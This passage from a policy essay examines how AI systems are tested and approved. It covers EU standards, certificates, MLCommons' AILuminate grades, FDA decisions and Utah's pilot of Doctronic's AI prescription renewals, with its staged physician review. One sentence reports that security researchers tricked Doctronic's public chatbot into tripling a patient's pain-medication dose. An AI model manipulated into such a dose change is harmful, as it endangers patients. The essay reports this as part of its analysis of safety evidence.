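Work on accuracy is much less advanced. An earlier list from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official standards site, shows one draft covering both accuracy and robustness. By July 2026, the site's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) listed a European draft on evaluating computer vision and an international one on language processing, but no general draft on accuracy. On its page *AI trustworthiness framework*, the German standards institute DIN dates the start of a separate accuracy project, prEN 18229-4, to 4 August 2026, almost a year after the deadline for finishing it. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027.

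StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the planned content as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance that aren't specific to any sector. Such a general document can hardly set a limit on how many urgent messages a clinic's software may miss. It will more likely cover how vendors should choose, measure and report a metric. That would still help the clinic if it stopped vendors from reporting only overall accuracy when one kind of error is much worse than the other.

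Choosing metrics partly means choosing whose errors count, so it matters who chooses and how openly. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in 2025 that they could skip the formal vote on a draft if the preceding consultation had gone well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary, and says the consultation stays open to all national members and stakeholders. When the vote is skipped, comments from the consultation have to wait for the standard's next version. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

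### Certificates that vendors can buy

A vendor that wants something to show customers before 2027 can get a voluntary certificate. The best known is for ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation. An auditor examines the organisation's policies, responsibilities and risk assessments. The certificate states that the management system meets the standard, but does not give an error rate for any product.

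MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks, objects that ISO/IEC 42001 does not specify the measurements needed to show that a model's risks are within acceptable limits. MLCommons offers such measurements, so it has an interest in making this objection. The Commission objects instead that the standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality management that the AI Act requires, which is why it asked for EN 18286.

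A management certificate can still give the clinic evidence of how the vendor handles errors found in use, whereas a test score shows only how one version of the software did on the test. If a nurse reports that the software put a message about a stroke in the routine pile, a good management system makes someone at the vendor responsible for investigating and for checking the next update for the same fault.

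Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes three more services that BSI, the British standards body, announced in October 2026. One prepares makers of high-risk biometric systems for the AI Act's outside assessment, which BSI cannot yet carry out officially. The other two are open to vendors like the clinic's.

BSI's performance assessment tests a finished application built on a language model, such as a chatbot or a tool that summarizes documents. Testers can measure whether answers are correct, consistent with the facts, relevant and free of toxic language. They test the application with the customer's own data, instructions and safeguards in place. This avoids having to infer the application's performance from the model's score alone, since a model that does well alone may do badly once a company connects it to an outdated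 database. The customer receives an evaluation of the results that identifies strengths and areas for improvement. Biometric Update's coverage of the assessment mentions neither a pass mark nor any weighting of errors by cost.

BSI's risk management assessment uses guidance from NIST and ISO to examine how well a vendor identifies and controls the risks of a particular product. A vendor that passes gets a technical report, a certificate and the right to a BSI "Mark of Trust". A separate service measures how well a product works, but it produces an evaluation, not a mark. A buyer who sees the mark could easily assume that BSI had measured the product's error rate.

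Biometric Update advises companies to ask what the assessor will examine and against which requirements, who the assessor is, and who will recognize the result. Buyers could usefully ask the same questions. BSI quotes a survey in which 67 per cent of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation had validated them. The figure suggests some demand for certificates, but those leaders may have had different kinds of validation in mind.

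### AILuminate's grades

MLCommons comes closest to turning a benchmark score into a certificate. Its AILuminate benchmark tests whether general-purpose chatbots respond safely to prompts in 12 categories of hazard. In version 1.1, the official test has 1,000 secret prompts per category in each language. A group of AI models flags responses that break the rules, and MLCommons gives the chatbot one of five grades, defined mostly by comparison with a reference system based on the safest openly available models with fewer than 15 billion parameters.

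| Grade | Responses that break the rules | If the reference system's rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| Very good | Less than half the reference rate | Below 1% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference rate | Above 3% |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate | Above 6% |

Suppose a chatbot breaks the rules in 2 per cent of its responses, as the reference system does, and is graded "good". If better small models come out and the reference rate falls to 1 per cent, the same chatbot is graded only "fair", although it is as safe as before. That is reasonable if the grade is meant to help a buyer compare products, but the buyer can't tell from it whether 2 per cent is low enough for the intended use.

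MLCommons describes the grade "good" on its website both as "a competitive level of safety" for a chatbot and as "the minimum acceptable level of safety", given the present state of the art. Comparison with the reference system can support the first claim. The second would require someone to decide how much harm is acceptable, which can't be determined from a ratio between two chatbots. MLCommons also warns that buyers should not rely on the benchmark alone and that a good grade doesn't mean a system is free of risk.

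Only the top grade has a fixed limit: a chatbot must break the rules on fewer than 0.1 per cent of prompts, which allows up to 11 violations in 12,000. But even if the prompts are independent and the marking is perfect, 11 violations are compatible with a true rate of about 0.15 per cent. Ruling out a true rate above 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence would require no more than six violations.

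AILuminate's grades count violations without weighting them by severity, so they don't measure how much harm the errors would cause. They also don't penalize unhelpful answers. MLCommons concedes that a chatbot could avoid every violation by producing nothing useful, though it expects such systems to be outliers. AILuminate would therefore not detect the harm from omissions that NOHARM measured. It also uses single artificial prompts, so it can't show what happens over a long conversation with someone in distress.

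MLCommons is more careful than many vendors about defining which system it has tested. It grades a complete system in a fixed configuration and treats it as a different system after any change that affects its responses, even a change to its standing instructions. A clinic could adopt the same rule.

In February 2026 MLCommons announced an assurance program around the benchmark, with backing from KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. Developers could run practice tests while improving a model and official tests when it is ready. In Scriven's terms, the benchmark would serve for both formative and summative evaluation. The results would feed into a "risk label" for managers and buyers without technical training. These readers will be the least able to tell that the label shows a ratio to other chatbots, so its wording will matter a good deal.

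### Evidence for a stated use

Before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a new kind of medical device, it asks whether the probable health benefits outweigh the probable risks when people use the device for its intended purpose, under the stated conditions. This comparison includes the harm from errors, although the FDA doesn't usually put it in dollars.

In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, the first AI system to screen for diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the images. The authorization covered adults with diabetes who had not been diagnosed with the eye disease, and photographs from one model of camera. The company had tested the system on 900 patients at ten primary care sites, where the sites' own staff took the photographs. Michael Abràmoff and colleagues reported that it caught 87.2 per cent of cases and cleared 90.7 per cent of patients without the disease,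 above goals of 85 and 82.5 per cent set in advance. It gave a result for 96.1 per cent of patients and abstained on the rest. Because the trial was not large, the true share of cases caught could be below the goal, with a 95 per cent interval from 81.8 to 91.2 per cent.

Another FDA decision from 2018, on software called ContaCT, is closer to the clinic's problem. ContaCT searches brain scans for a blocked artery and alerts a specialist if it finds one. The company compared the software's results on 300 past scans with the readings of two neuroradiologists, and showed that the software alerted a specialist sooner than the usual process did. Under the FDA's rule for this type of device, the software may not remove any scan from the queue, and usual care remains the default for every patient, so if the software misses a blockage, a radiologist still reads the scan at the normal time.

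The clinic could restrict its software in the same way. Nurses would still read every message in order of arrival, and the software would only add an alert to those it classified as urgent. A missed message would then wait about as long as it does now, provided the alerts don't take up too much of the nurses' time. The error rate would be the same, but a miss would do far less harm. A certificate that specifies the use can require an arrangement like this, which a benchmark score cannot reflect.

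The FDA's route has weaknesses too. Most devices do not go through a full review of benefits and risks. Instead, their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale with the same intended use. In 2021, Eric Wu and colleagues reported that 126 of the 130 FDA-cleared or approved AI devices they examined had undergone only retrospective studies, which test a system on past cases. Such a study often amounts to a benchmark, though one chosen for a particular use. Some software that advises clinicians falls outside the FDA's authority if the clinicians can check the basis of its advice for themselves.

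| | What the assessor examines | Performance tested? | Do error costs count? | Who sets the pass mark? | What the result states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most Annex III uses | Finished system and provider's procedures | Yes, by the provider | Through the judgment of acceptable risk | The provider | The system meets the Act |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisation | No | Only in its own risk assessments | The standard, for procedures only | The management system meets the standard |
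| BSI performance assessment | Finished application | Yes | No stated weighting | No stated pass mark | Results, strengths and weaknesses |
| AILuminate | Chatbot in a fixed configuration | Yes | No | MLCommons, mostly relative to other systems | A safety grade |
| FDA | Device for a stated use | Usually | Yes, in a full review | The FDA, case by case | The device may be sold for that use |

Only one row of the table describes a review in which someone other than the seller weighs the harm from errors against the benefits before the product goes on sale. That review is also the slowest and most expensive of these routes, and few makers of ordinary office software would accept it.

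### The argument over common benchmarks

Under the AI Act, three vendors could each choose their own metric and test data. One might declare 95 per cent accuracy, another an AUC of 0.93 and the third a miss rate of 5 per cent, each on a different set of messages. The clinic could not tell which product is best. If all three products had to take the same test, the clinic could at least compare them. MLCommons makes this argument for AILuminate, which it describes as a single measure for every system, in addition to whatever tests each owner runs.

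A common benchmark is also cheap to run. Once someone has written the prompts, testing another chatbot takes little more than computer time, while the Swedish mammography trial needed about 106,000 women and years of follow-up. Small vendors could afford the benchmark but not a trial like that. And if a certifier turns a product down because of a test with a fixed scoring rule, the vendor can ask for a second run or show that an answer in the key is wrong. An expert panel's opinion that a product doesn't seem ready is much harder to dispute.

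The AI Act names benchmarks among the tools for deciding which general-purpose models are powerful enough to need extra rules, so the Commission has a direct interest in whether they work. Some of the strongest criticism of benchmarks comes from its own researchers. The Joint Research Centre's *AI benchmarking* (2025) summarizes a review that covers about 110 studies and sorts the problems with benchmarks into nine groups. Some of these, such as vague definitions and weak construct validity, also appear in Bean and colleagues' review. The researchers are especially worried about tests of fairness and bias, where a precise score can give a false sense of certainty. They add that companies often build benchmarks to impress customers, which discourages self-criticism, and that new tests appear too slowly to flag risks in time.

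The review leaves out tests that involve people directly. It covers studies that found shortcomings, so it can't show what share of benchmarks is bad. Its findings still matter to a regulator without that figure, because the regulator will be relying on one particular benchmark and has to know whether it is sound.

Defenders of an official benchmark can argue that clearer definitions and secret, regularly refreshed prompts would fix many of these faults. Vendors who choose their own tests have the same validity problems and can also pick whichever test gives them the best score. Critics reply that a shared mistake does more damage. One vendor's use of unrepresentative messages makes one product's score misleading, but if the official benchmark uses them, every vendor has a reason to tune its product to the wrong messages, and all the scores are misleading in the same direction.

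The Joint Research Centre and MLCommons are closer in their views than this suggests. The Joint Research Centre accepts that regulators can rely on benchmarks under certain conditions, such as clear documentation, realistic tasks, regular updates, and an evaluation of errors and unintended consequences alongside performance. It also wants policymakers to help decide which benchmarks people can trust. MLCommons publishes a list of what its AILuminate benchmark leaves out.

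Certification schemes and laws have not resolved the conflict between keeping test prompts secret and letting vendors contest a result. After an official AILuminate test, the vendor receives only the grades and can't see which secret prompts its system failed. If the grades differ significantly from those on the practice test, the vendor can ask MLCommons to investigate. A certifier whose decision could keep a product off the market would probably have to offer more, for instance by letting an independent reviewer read the failed prompts under a confidentiality agreement.

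## What evidence, added to a benchmark, could support approval?

Utah has had to answer this question for a real product. In January 2026 it announced a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic, a US telehealth company, renews prescriptions. The system had gone live in December, according to Deseret News (2026). A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle, and the system checks the prescription against a national database. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent health changes before either renewing the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passing the case to a physician.

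Utah law reserves this work for licensed professionals, so the state had to promise not to enforce some of its rules. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms, which last 12 months. The state expressly does not endorse the product, but for patients the agreement has the effect of an approval.

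### A score from a different task

Doctronic's main evidence was a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, in which its system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 per cent of cases. Urgent care deals mostly with new complaints. The study did not test the decision that a prescription renewal requires, which is whether a drug that someone has taken for months or years is still right for them. That decision may depend on a recent blood test.

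The figure is also less impressive than it looks, because agreement about treatment seems to have been easy to reach. Of the 500 cases, the system's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 405 (81 per cent), but the treatment plans differed in only four. So in at least 91 cases the system put a different diagnosis first and still counted as agreeing about treatment. That can be reasonable, since many infections call for the same advice. Doctronic's two founders are among the study's authors.

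### Stages, exclusions and escalation

Utah relied on physician review as well as that score. For the first 250 patients, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the system sends renewals itself and physicians review all of them afterwards. From then on, physicians review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

Press accounts of these stages differ. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the first stage covers 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would be a much larger test than the agreement requires. The agreement requires 250 patients in total, for a list of about 190 drugs, so the average drug might come up only once or twice. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians check only 10 per cent of cases in the second stage.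 If that is right, they would review about 100 of the 1,000 patients' renewals instead of all of them.

The system can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and injections aren't on the list. It has to pass a case to a physician if the information conflicts or the case is complicated, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. Like the FDA's restrictions on ContaCT, these limits reduce the harm errors can do.

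The original drug list had flaws. It included flecainide, one of the two drugs that increased deaths in the CAST heart trial. Some patients benefit from flecainide, but a wrong renewal can be dangerous. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed removing it in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The same memo describes the list as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet it proposes requiring blood tests for patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone and on certain blood thinners. Utah has since dropped two drugs, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

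If physicians found no serious error in the first 250 patients' renewals, the upper bound on the rate would be 3/250, or 1.2 per cent, by the rule of three. That result would still be compatible with twelve serious errors among the next 1,000 patients. If physicians found no serious errors among those 1,000 either, the bound would fall to 3/1,250, or 0.24 per cent.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure at each stage, such as how often physicians agree with the system, but sets no pass mark for any of these measures. The state can end the pilot at any time, but nobody has to say beforehand which results would lead it to do so.

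### The five-month results

Utah published results for the first five months in May 2026. News reports give two agreement rates, 91 and 97 per cent, because they count different things. The table shows what happened to every 100 requests, rounded to whole numbers, based on the percentages in Fierce Healthcare and in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

| System's decision | Physicians' view | Requests |
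|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 66 |
| Renew | First wanted more information, second agreed with the system | 4 |
| Renew | Neither agreed | 2 |
| Pass to a physician | Appropriate | 19 |
| Pass to a physician | Overly cautious | 9 |

The first physician agreed with 91 per cent of the proposed renewals. The 97 per cent agreement rate also includes renewals that only the second physician accepted. A case went to a second physician only if the first had hesitated, so second opinions could only raise the rate. If second physicians had also reviewed the renewals that the first accepted, they would probably have questioned some.

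The reviewers judged each renewal by the information the system had gathered, so if the system failed to ask about fainting spells, the reviewer might not know about them either. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has begun an independent review. Neither rate shows whether a missing test hardly mattered or would have revealed failing kidneys.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* web page gives some information about severity in an update from about three months into the pilot. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as carrying at most a "minor-to-moderate risk", and nobody had reported a serious incident. But a physician was approving every renewal at that stage, so the lack of reported incidents reflects the physician's review as well as the system's performance. The office also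 had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

### The licensing board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the pilot immediately. It had learned of the agreement only after the system was in use. The board argued that each renewal is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and check that the drug still works. A patient who keeps renewing without these checks may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians similarly argues that a refill request can be a chance to notice a worsening illness.

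The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It refused to suspend the pilot because a licensed physician was still reviewing every decision, and said several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. It also invited the board to look at the results as they came in, and the state and the board have since set up a working group.

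That reply is convincing for the first stage but not for the later ones, when the system will send renewals without a physician approving them first. As of July, Doctronic expected to switch to fully automated refills soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

In its May memo, the office conceded part of the board's case. The database shows which prescriptions a patient has filled, but not her kidney function, blood pressure or latest hospital visit. The office acknowledged that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot treats. It also argued that pharmacists and telehealth doctors already renew prescriptions without full records, and noted that roughly a fifth of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It therefore proposed encouraging patients to share their records but not requiring it.

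Security researchers tricked Doctronic's public chatbot into tripling a patient's dose of pain medication, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). The Utah version has some separate safeguards. Patients who want to deceive the system are still a risk, and reviewing 250 ordinary requests would provide little evidence about that risk.

### Running silently beside current practice

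Before the pilot, Doctronic could have run its system in the background. Patients would have asked their own doctors for renewals as usual, while the system made its own decision on each request without showing it to anyone. Researchers could then have compared the two sets of decisions and followed the patients' records for some months.

Jethro Kwong and colleagues described such a silent trial in 2022. Their system predicted from ultrasound images whether a baby's kidney was obstructed, and its AUC had been 0.90 in development. On new patients at the same hospital it fell to 0.50, no better than chance, but no patient received worse care because of the failure. The team traced the drop to changes in the patients' ages, which kidney was affected, and the image format. After they corrected for these, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91.

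A silent run uses the real mix of patients, so it gives the base rate and both error rates for the intended use. It can also help researchers estimate the harm an error would cause. If the system would have renewed a drug that the doctor stopped, they can read in the record why she stopped it and ask specialists what another 90 days on the drug might have done. They can't observe that harm, because the patient didn't get the renewal. A silent run also can't show how patients answer a chatbot or whether pharmacists catch its mistakes.

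The first stage in Utah has some of the same advantages, but the physicians see the system's recommendation before they decide and may be inclined to accept it. Doctronic could hide the recommendation from some physicians until they have decided.

### Releasing in stages with a stopping rule

A stopping rule specifies in advance which results will end or pause a release. The simplest rule for Utah would be to stop if any of the first 250 patients' renewals contained a serious error. A system that makes such errors in 1 per cent of renewals would have only an 8 per cent chance of passing. But a system that makes them in 0.1 per cent of renewals would still have a 22 per cent chance of being stopped. Whoever writes the rule has to weigh the risk of passing the first system against the risk of stopping the second.

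The rule can also set the size of the next stage. After 250 patients without a serious error, the error rate could still be as high as 1.2 per cent. If the state were willing to risk an average of one serious error in the next stage, that stage should include about 83 patients (83 × 1.2 per cent is about 1). The total could grow by a third after each stage without a serious error, so it would take nine further stages to pass 3,000 patients. Utah's next stage is 1,000 patients, which may be acceptable if physicians review each renewal within a day or so and the drug causes harm slowly, but would be reckless for a drug that can kill with the first dose.

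Staged release uses the system on a limited number of real patients at a time, which lets researchers see how much harm its errors cause while limiting the total harm. That limit fails if the harm takes longer to appear than the stage lasts. For example, a patient who takes the wrong dose of a thyroid drug for ninety days may show no visible damage until the next stage is under way.

### Randomised trials

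The state's best argument for the pilot is that patients who can't get a renewal may stop taking their medicine. Agreement rates have no bearing on that argument. Researchers could randomly assign patients to Doctronic or to ordinary renewal, then count missed doses and hospital stays in both groups. Those totals would include harm from both wrong and delayed renewals, so no one would have to estimate either.

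The pilot has no such comparison group, and people who choose to renew through a chatbot probably differ from those who don't. The office lists this self-selection among the reasons it can't yet judge the system's safety.

Trials need many patients when bad outcomes are uncommon. If 1 per cent of patients on ordinary renewals go to hospital because of their medicines, researchers would need about 7,700 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 1.5 per cent. Even the Kenyan trial, with nearly 10,000 patients, did not settle whether its tool prevented treatment failures. Trials can therefore measure common harms and total benefit well, but they are unlikely to detect a catastrophic error that occurs once in 50,000 renewals.

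### Watching the system after release

Monitoring can cover far more cases than a trial, but reviewers usually check only a sample of them closely. Suppose Doctronic renews 2,000 prescriptions a month and makes a serious error in one of every 1,000, or two a month. If physicians review a random 10 per cent of renewals, they will find a serious error about once every five months, after about ten have occurred. They would catch more of these errors by reviewing every renewal of a blood thinner and only a few of the allergy tablets.

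A larger sample won't reveal errors that are missing from the record. A reviewer who sees only the conversation can't know what the patient forgot to mention. If an elderly man on a diuretic faints and breaks his hip, his family may blame his age. A woman whom the system wrongly refuses may give up, and her missed doses won't be recorded as anyone's error.

Incident reports depend on somebody connecting a harm to the AI system and writing it down. In 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of drug side effects and found a median under-reporting rate of 94 per cent. An absence of reports is therefore weak evidence of safety, though a single report can reveal a danger that no tester thought of.

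Insurance and court claims give errors a dollar value, but they miss many injuries, and the vendor's contract can make them miss more. Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed removing that clause for renewals and lifting the limit. As long as such terms discourage people from suing, a vendor can have no claims against it even if many customers have been injured.

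### What a large record can establish

Waymo's driverless taxis have one of the largest public records of an AI system in use. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues (2025) analyzed 56.7 million miles driven in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. They estimated that Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. The 95 per cent interval is wide, from 39 to 99 per cent fewer, because such crashes are rare. Waymo later reported on its website a 91 per cent reduction in these crashes over 96 million miles up to June 2025, and an 80 per cent reduction in crashes with any injury.

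These results count errors by the harm they did. How much safer the cars look depends on which human drivers they are compared with. Kusano and colleagues used human crashes on ordinary streets in the same areas and adjusted for where Waymo's cars drive. For crashes with any injury, they also raised the human rate to account for crashes not reported to the police, which increases Waymo's advantage. The human drivers include people who are drunk, exhausted or in old cars. That comparison is fair if a taxi replaces an average trip, but a passenger choosing between Waymo and a sober professional in a new car would want a stricter one.

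Luigi Di Lillo and colleagues (2024) made one such comparison using insurance claims. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models. The choice of comparison group made little difference to the result, although Waymo had only two injury claims in total.

Kusano and his co-authors work for Waymo, and Di Lillo's team came from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re. Both companies gain if people trust the cars. US rules require Waymo to report its crashes to the federal government, which publishes them, so outsiders can check the crash count used in the calculation, but the mileage comes from Waymo.

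A record of 96 million miles is still too short to show how Waymo compares on deaths. It can also miss dangerous behavior that has not yet hurt anyone. In late 2025 the Austin school district reported that cameras on its school buses had recorded Waymo's cars illegally passing the stopped buses at least 19 times that school year. According to the district, at least five of these incidents came after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem.

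### The safety case

A safety case connects this evidence to the approval decision. It is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with every claim supported by evidence, either directly or through other claims. British regulators have long required one for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms.

For Doctronic, the main claim might be that renewals without a physician's prior approval cause no more serious harm than ordinary renewals, for adults in Utah taking the listed drugs. It would depend on at least these claims:

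| Claim | Evidence so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The system decides well on the facts it has | 91 per cent agreement with the first physician | Independent reviewers, and a weight for each kind of disagreement |
| It has the facts it needs | Patient's answers and record of filled prescriptions | Laboratory results and recent diagnoses |
| Hard cases reach a physician | 28 per cent passed on, mostly with good reason | A count of cases it should have passed on but didn't |
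| Serious errors are rare enough | No serious incidents reported in the early months | An agreed limit, and enough cases to test it |
| Patients do at least as well as before | Anecdotes | A comparison group |

The 99.2 per cent figure from urgent care would go in the first row, as weak support from a related task. A benchmark built from real renewal requests could fill most of that row, and could also help with the third if it included enough cases that call for a physician. No benchmark of past cases could fill the last row. With the argument laid out this way, a regulator can see which gap is worth spending money on.

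A company can also write a safety case to justify a decision it has already made. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft type with 30 years of service must be safe. They also left about 40 per cent of the hazards they identified unresolved. To guard against this, regulators can ask somebody other than the vendor to look for the weakest claim in the safety case and try to refute it.

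### Approval after the system changes

A safety case describes one version of a system, and Doctronic plans to keep changing its system. One of its founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, and the other hopes to add injected drugs to the list. In its plan for the pilot, the company also promises regular updates. But the pilot's stages are based on the number of patients and do not restart when the software changes. If Doctronic alters the system after patient 200, the new version will have handled only 50 of the first 250 patients.

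According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, calls the wider danger "scope creep". Once an organisation has accepted a system, the vendor may be able to make large changes with much less scrutiny than the first version got.

After an update, a certifier can concentrate on what changed, because repeating every test each time would be too expensive and would discourage small repairs. Suppose Doctronic has stored 5,000 past requests and runs the old and new versions on all of them. If the two versions decide differently on 100, physicians can review only those. This works only for requests like the stored ones, so a new type of drug would need to go back to the first stage.

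Regulators can decide in advance which changes to a system need new approval. The FDA lets makers of AI devices submit a plan of expected changes, with the tests that each must pass. Once the FDA approves the plan, they can make those changes without a new application. The EU's AI Act similarly requires a new assessment for a substantial modification, but not for changes that the provider planned for in the first assessment.

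TS 104 008, a specification from the European standards body ETSI, describes continuous auditing. Each requirement is translated into quantities that can be measured while the system is in use, and conformity is reassessed as new measurements arrive or the system changes. A certificate then depends on current evidence and can lapse between annual inspections. For Doctronic, an auditor could track how often the system passes cases on and how often physicians disagree with it, separately for each drug. If the system suddenly passed on a smaller share of cases after an update, that would be a reason to pause.

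Continuous auditing works best for things a computer already records. A stroke six weeks after a wrong renewal will not appear in the audit unless somebody links the system's records to the hospital's. Someone also has to choose the limits, and Goodhart's law applies to the figures the auditor tracks.

### Whether the evidence takes too long

The office's memo cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. If Doctronic's system would prevent some of these deaths, every month that testing delays its use also leads to deaths. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves made this argument about driverless cars in a 2017 RAND report. In most of their scenarios, allowing cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers saved more lives over the following decades than waiting for nearly perfect ones.

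Their argument assumes that the cars are safer, which is the question to be settled before approval. The 125,000 deaths also have many causes. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30 per cent of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription, a figure that includes people who can't afford the drug. Nobody yet knows how many of these patients would use the system or take their pills because of it.

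Much of the evidence can also be gathered while patients use the product. In the first stage in Utah, people already get their renewals through Doctronic while physicians check them. The checks take up physicians' time, and the company saves little money until they end. That is a real burden for a small vendor, but a longer first stage does not deny anyone treatment.

A stronger objection is that staged release and trials expose people to risk. Patients in the second stage take drugs that no physician has approved in advance, partly so that the state can learn whether this is safe. Doctronic has to tell them they are dealing with an AI and get their consent, but a patient with no doctor and two pills left may not feel free to refuse. Approving the system on a benchmark score alone would expose more people to the same errors, with fewer reviewers looking for them. However, if an error would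 be both irreversible and catastrophic, no stage is small enough to make the risk acceptable, and the regulator has to exclude the use or keep a person in charge of it.

Utah's newer pilots come closer to matching the evidence to the harm that errors could cause. The state has agreed to involve third-party evaluators, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). August AI, another company that will renew prescriptions, needs written approval before it can reduce human oversight. A third company, Nolla Health, prescribes acne creams and gels, and a physician chosen by the licensing board oversees reviews of its prescriptions. Physicians check prescriptions in advance for only its first 100 patients. If they find no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be 3 per cent. A regulator might accept that for creams whose most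 likely side effects are redness and peeling, but 100 patients would be far too few for a blood thinner.
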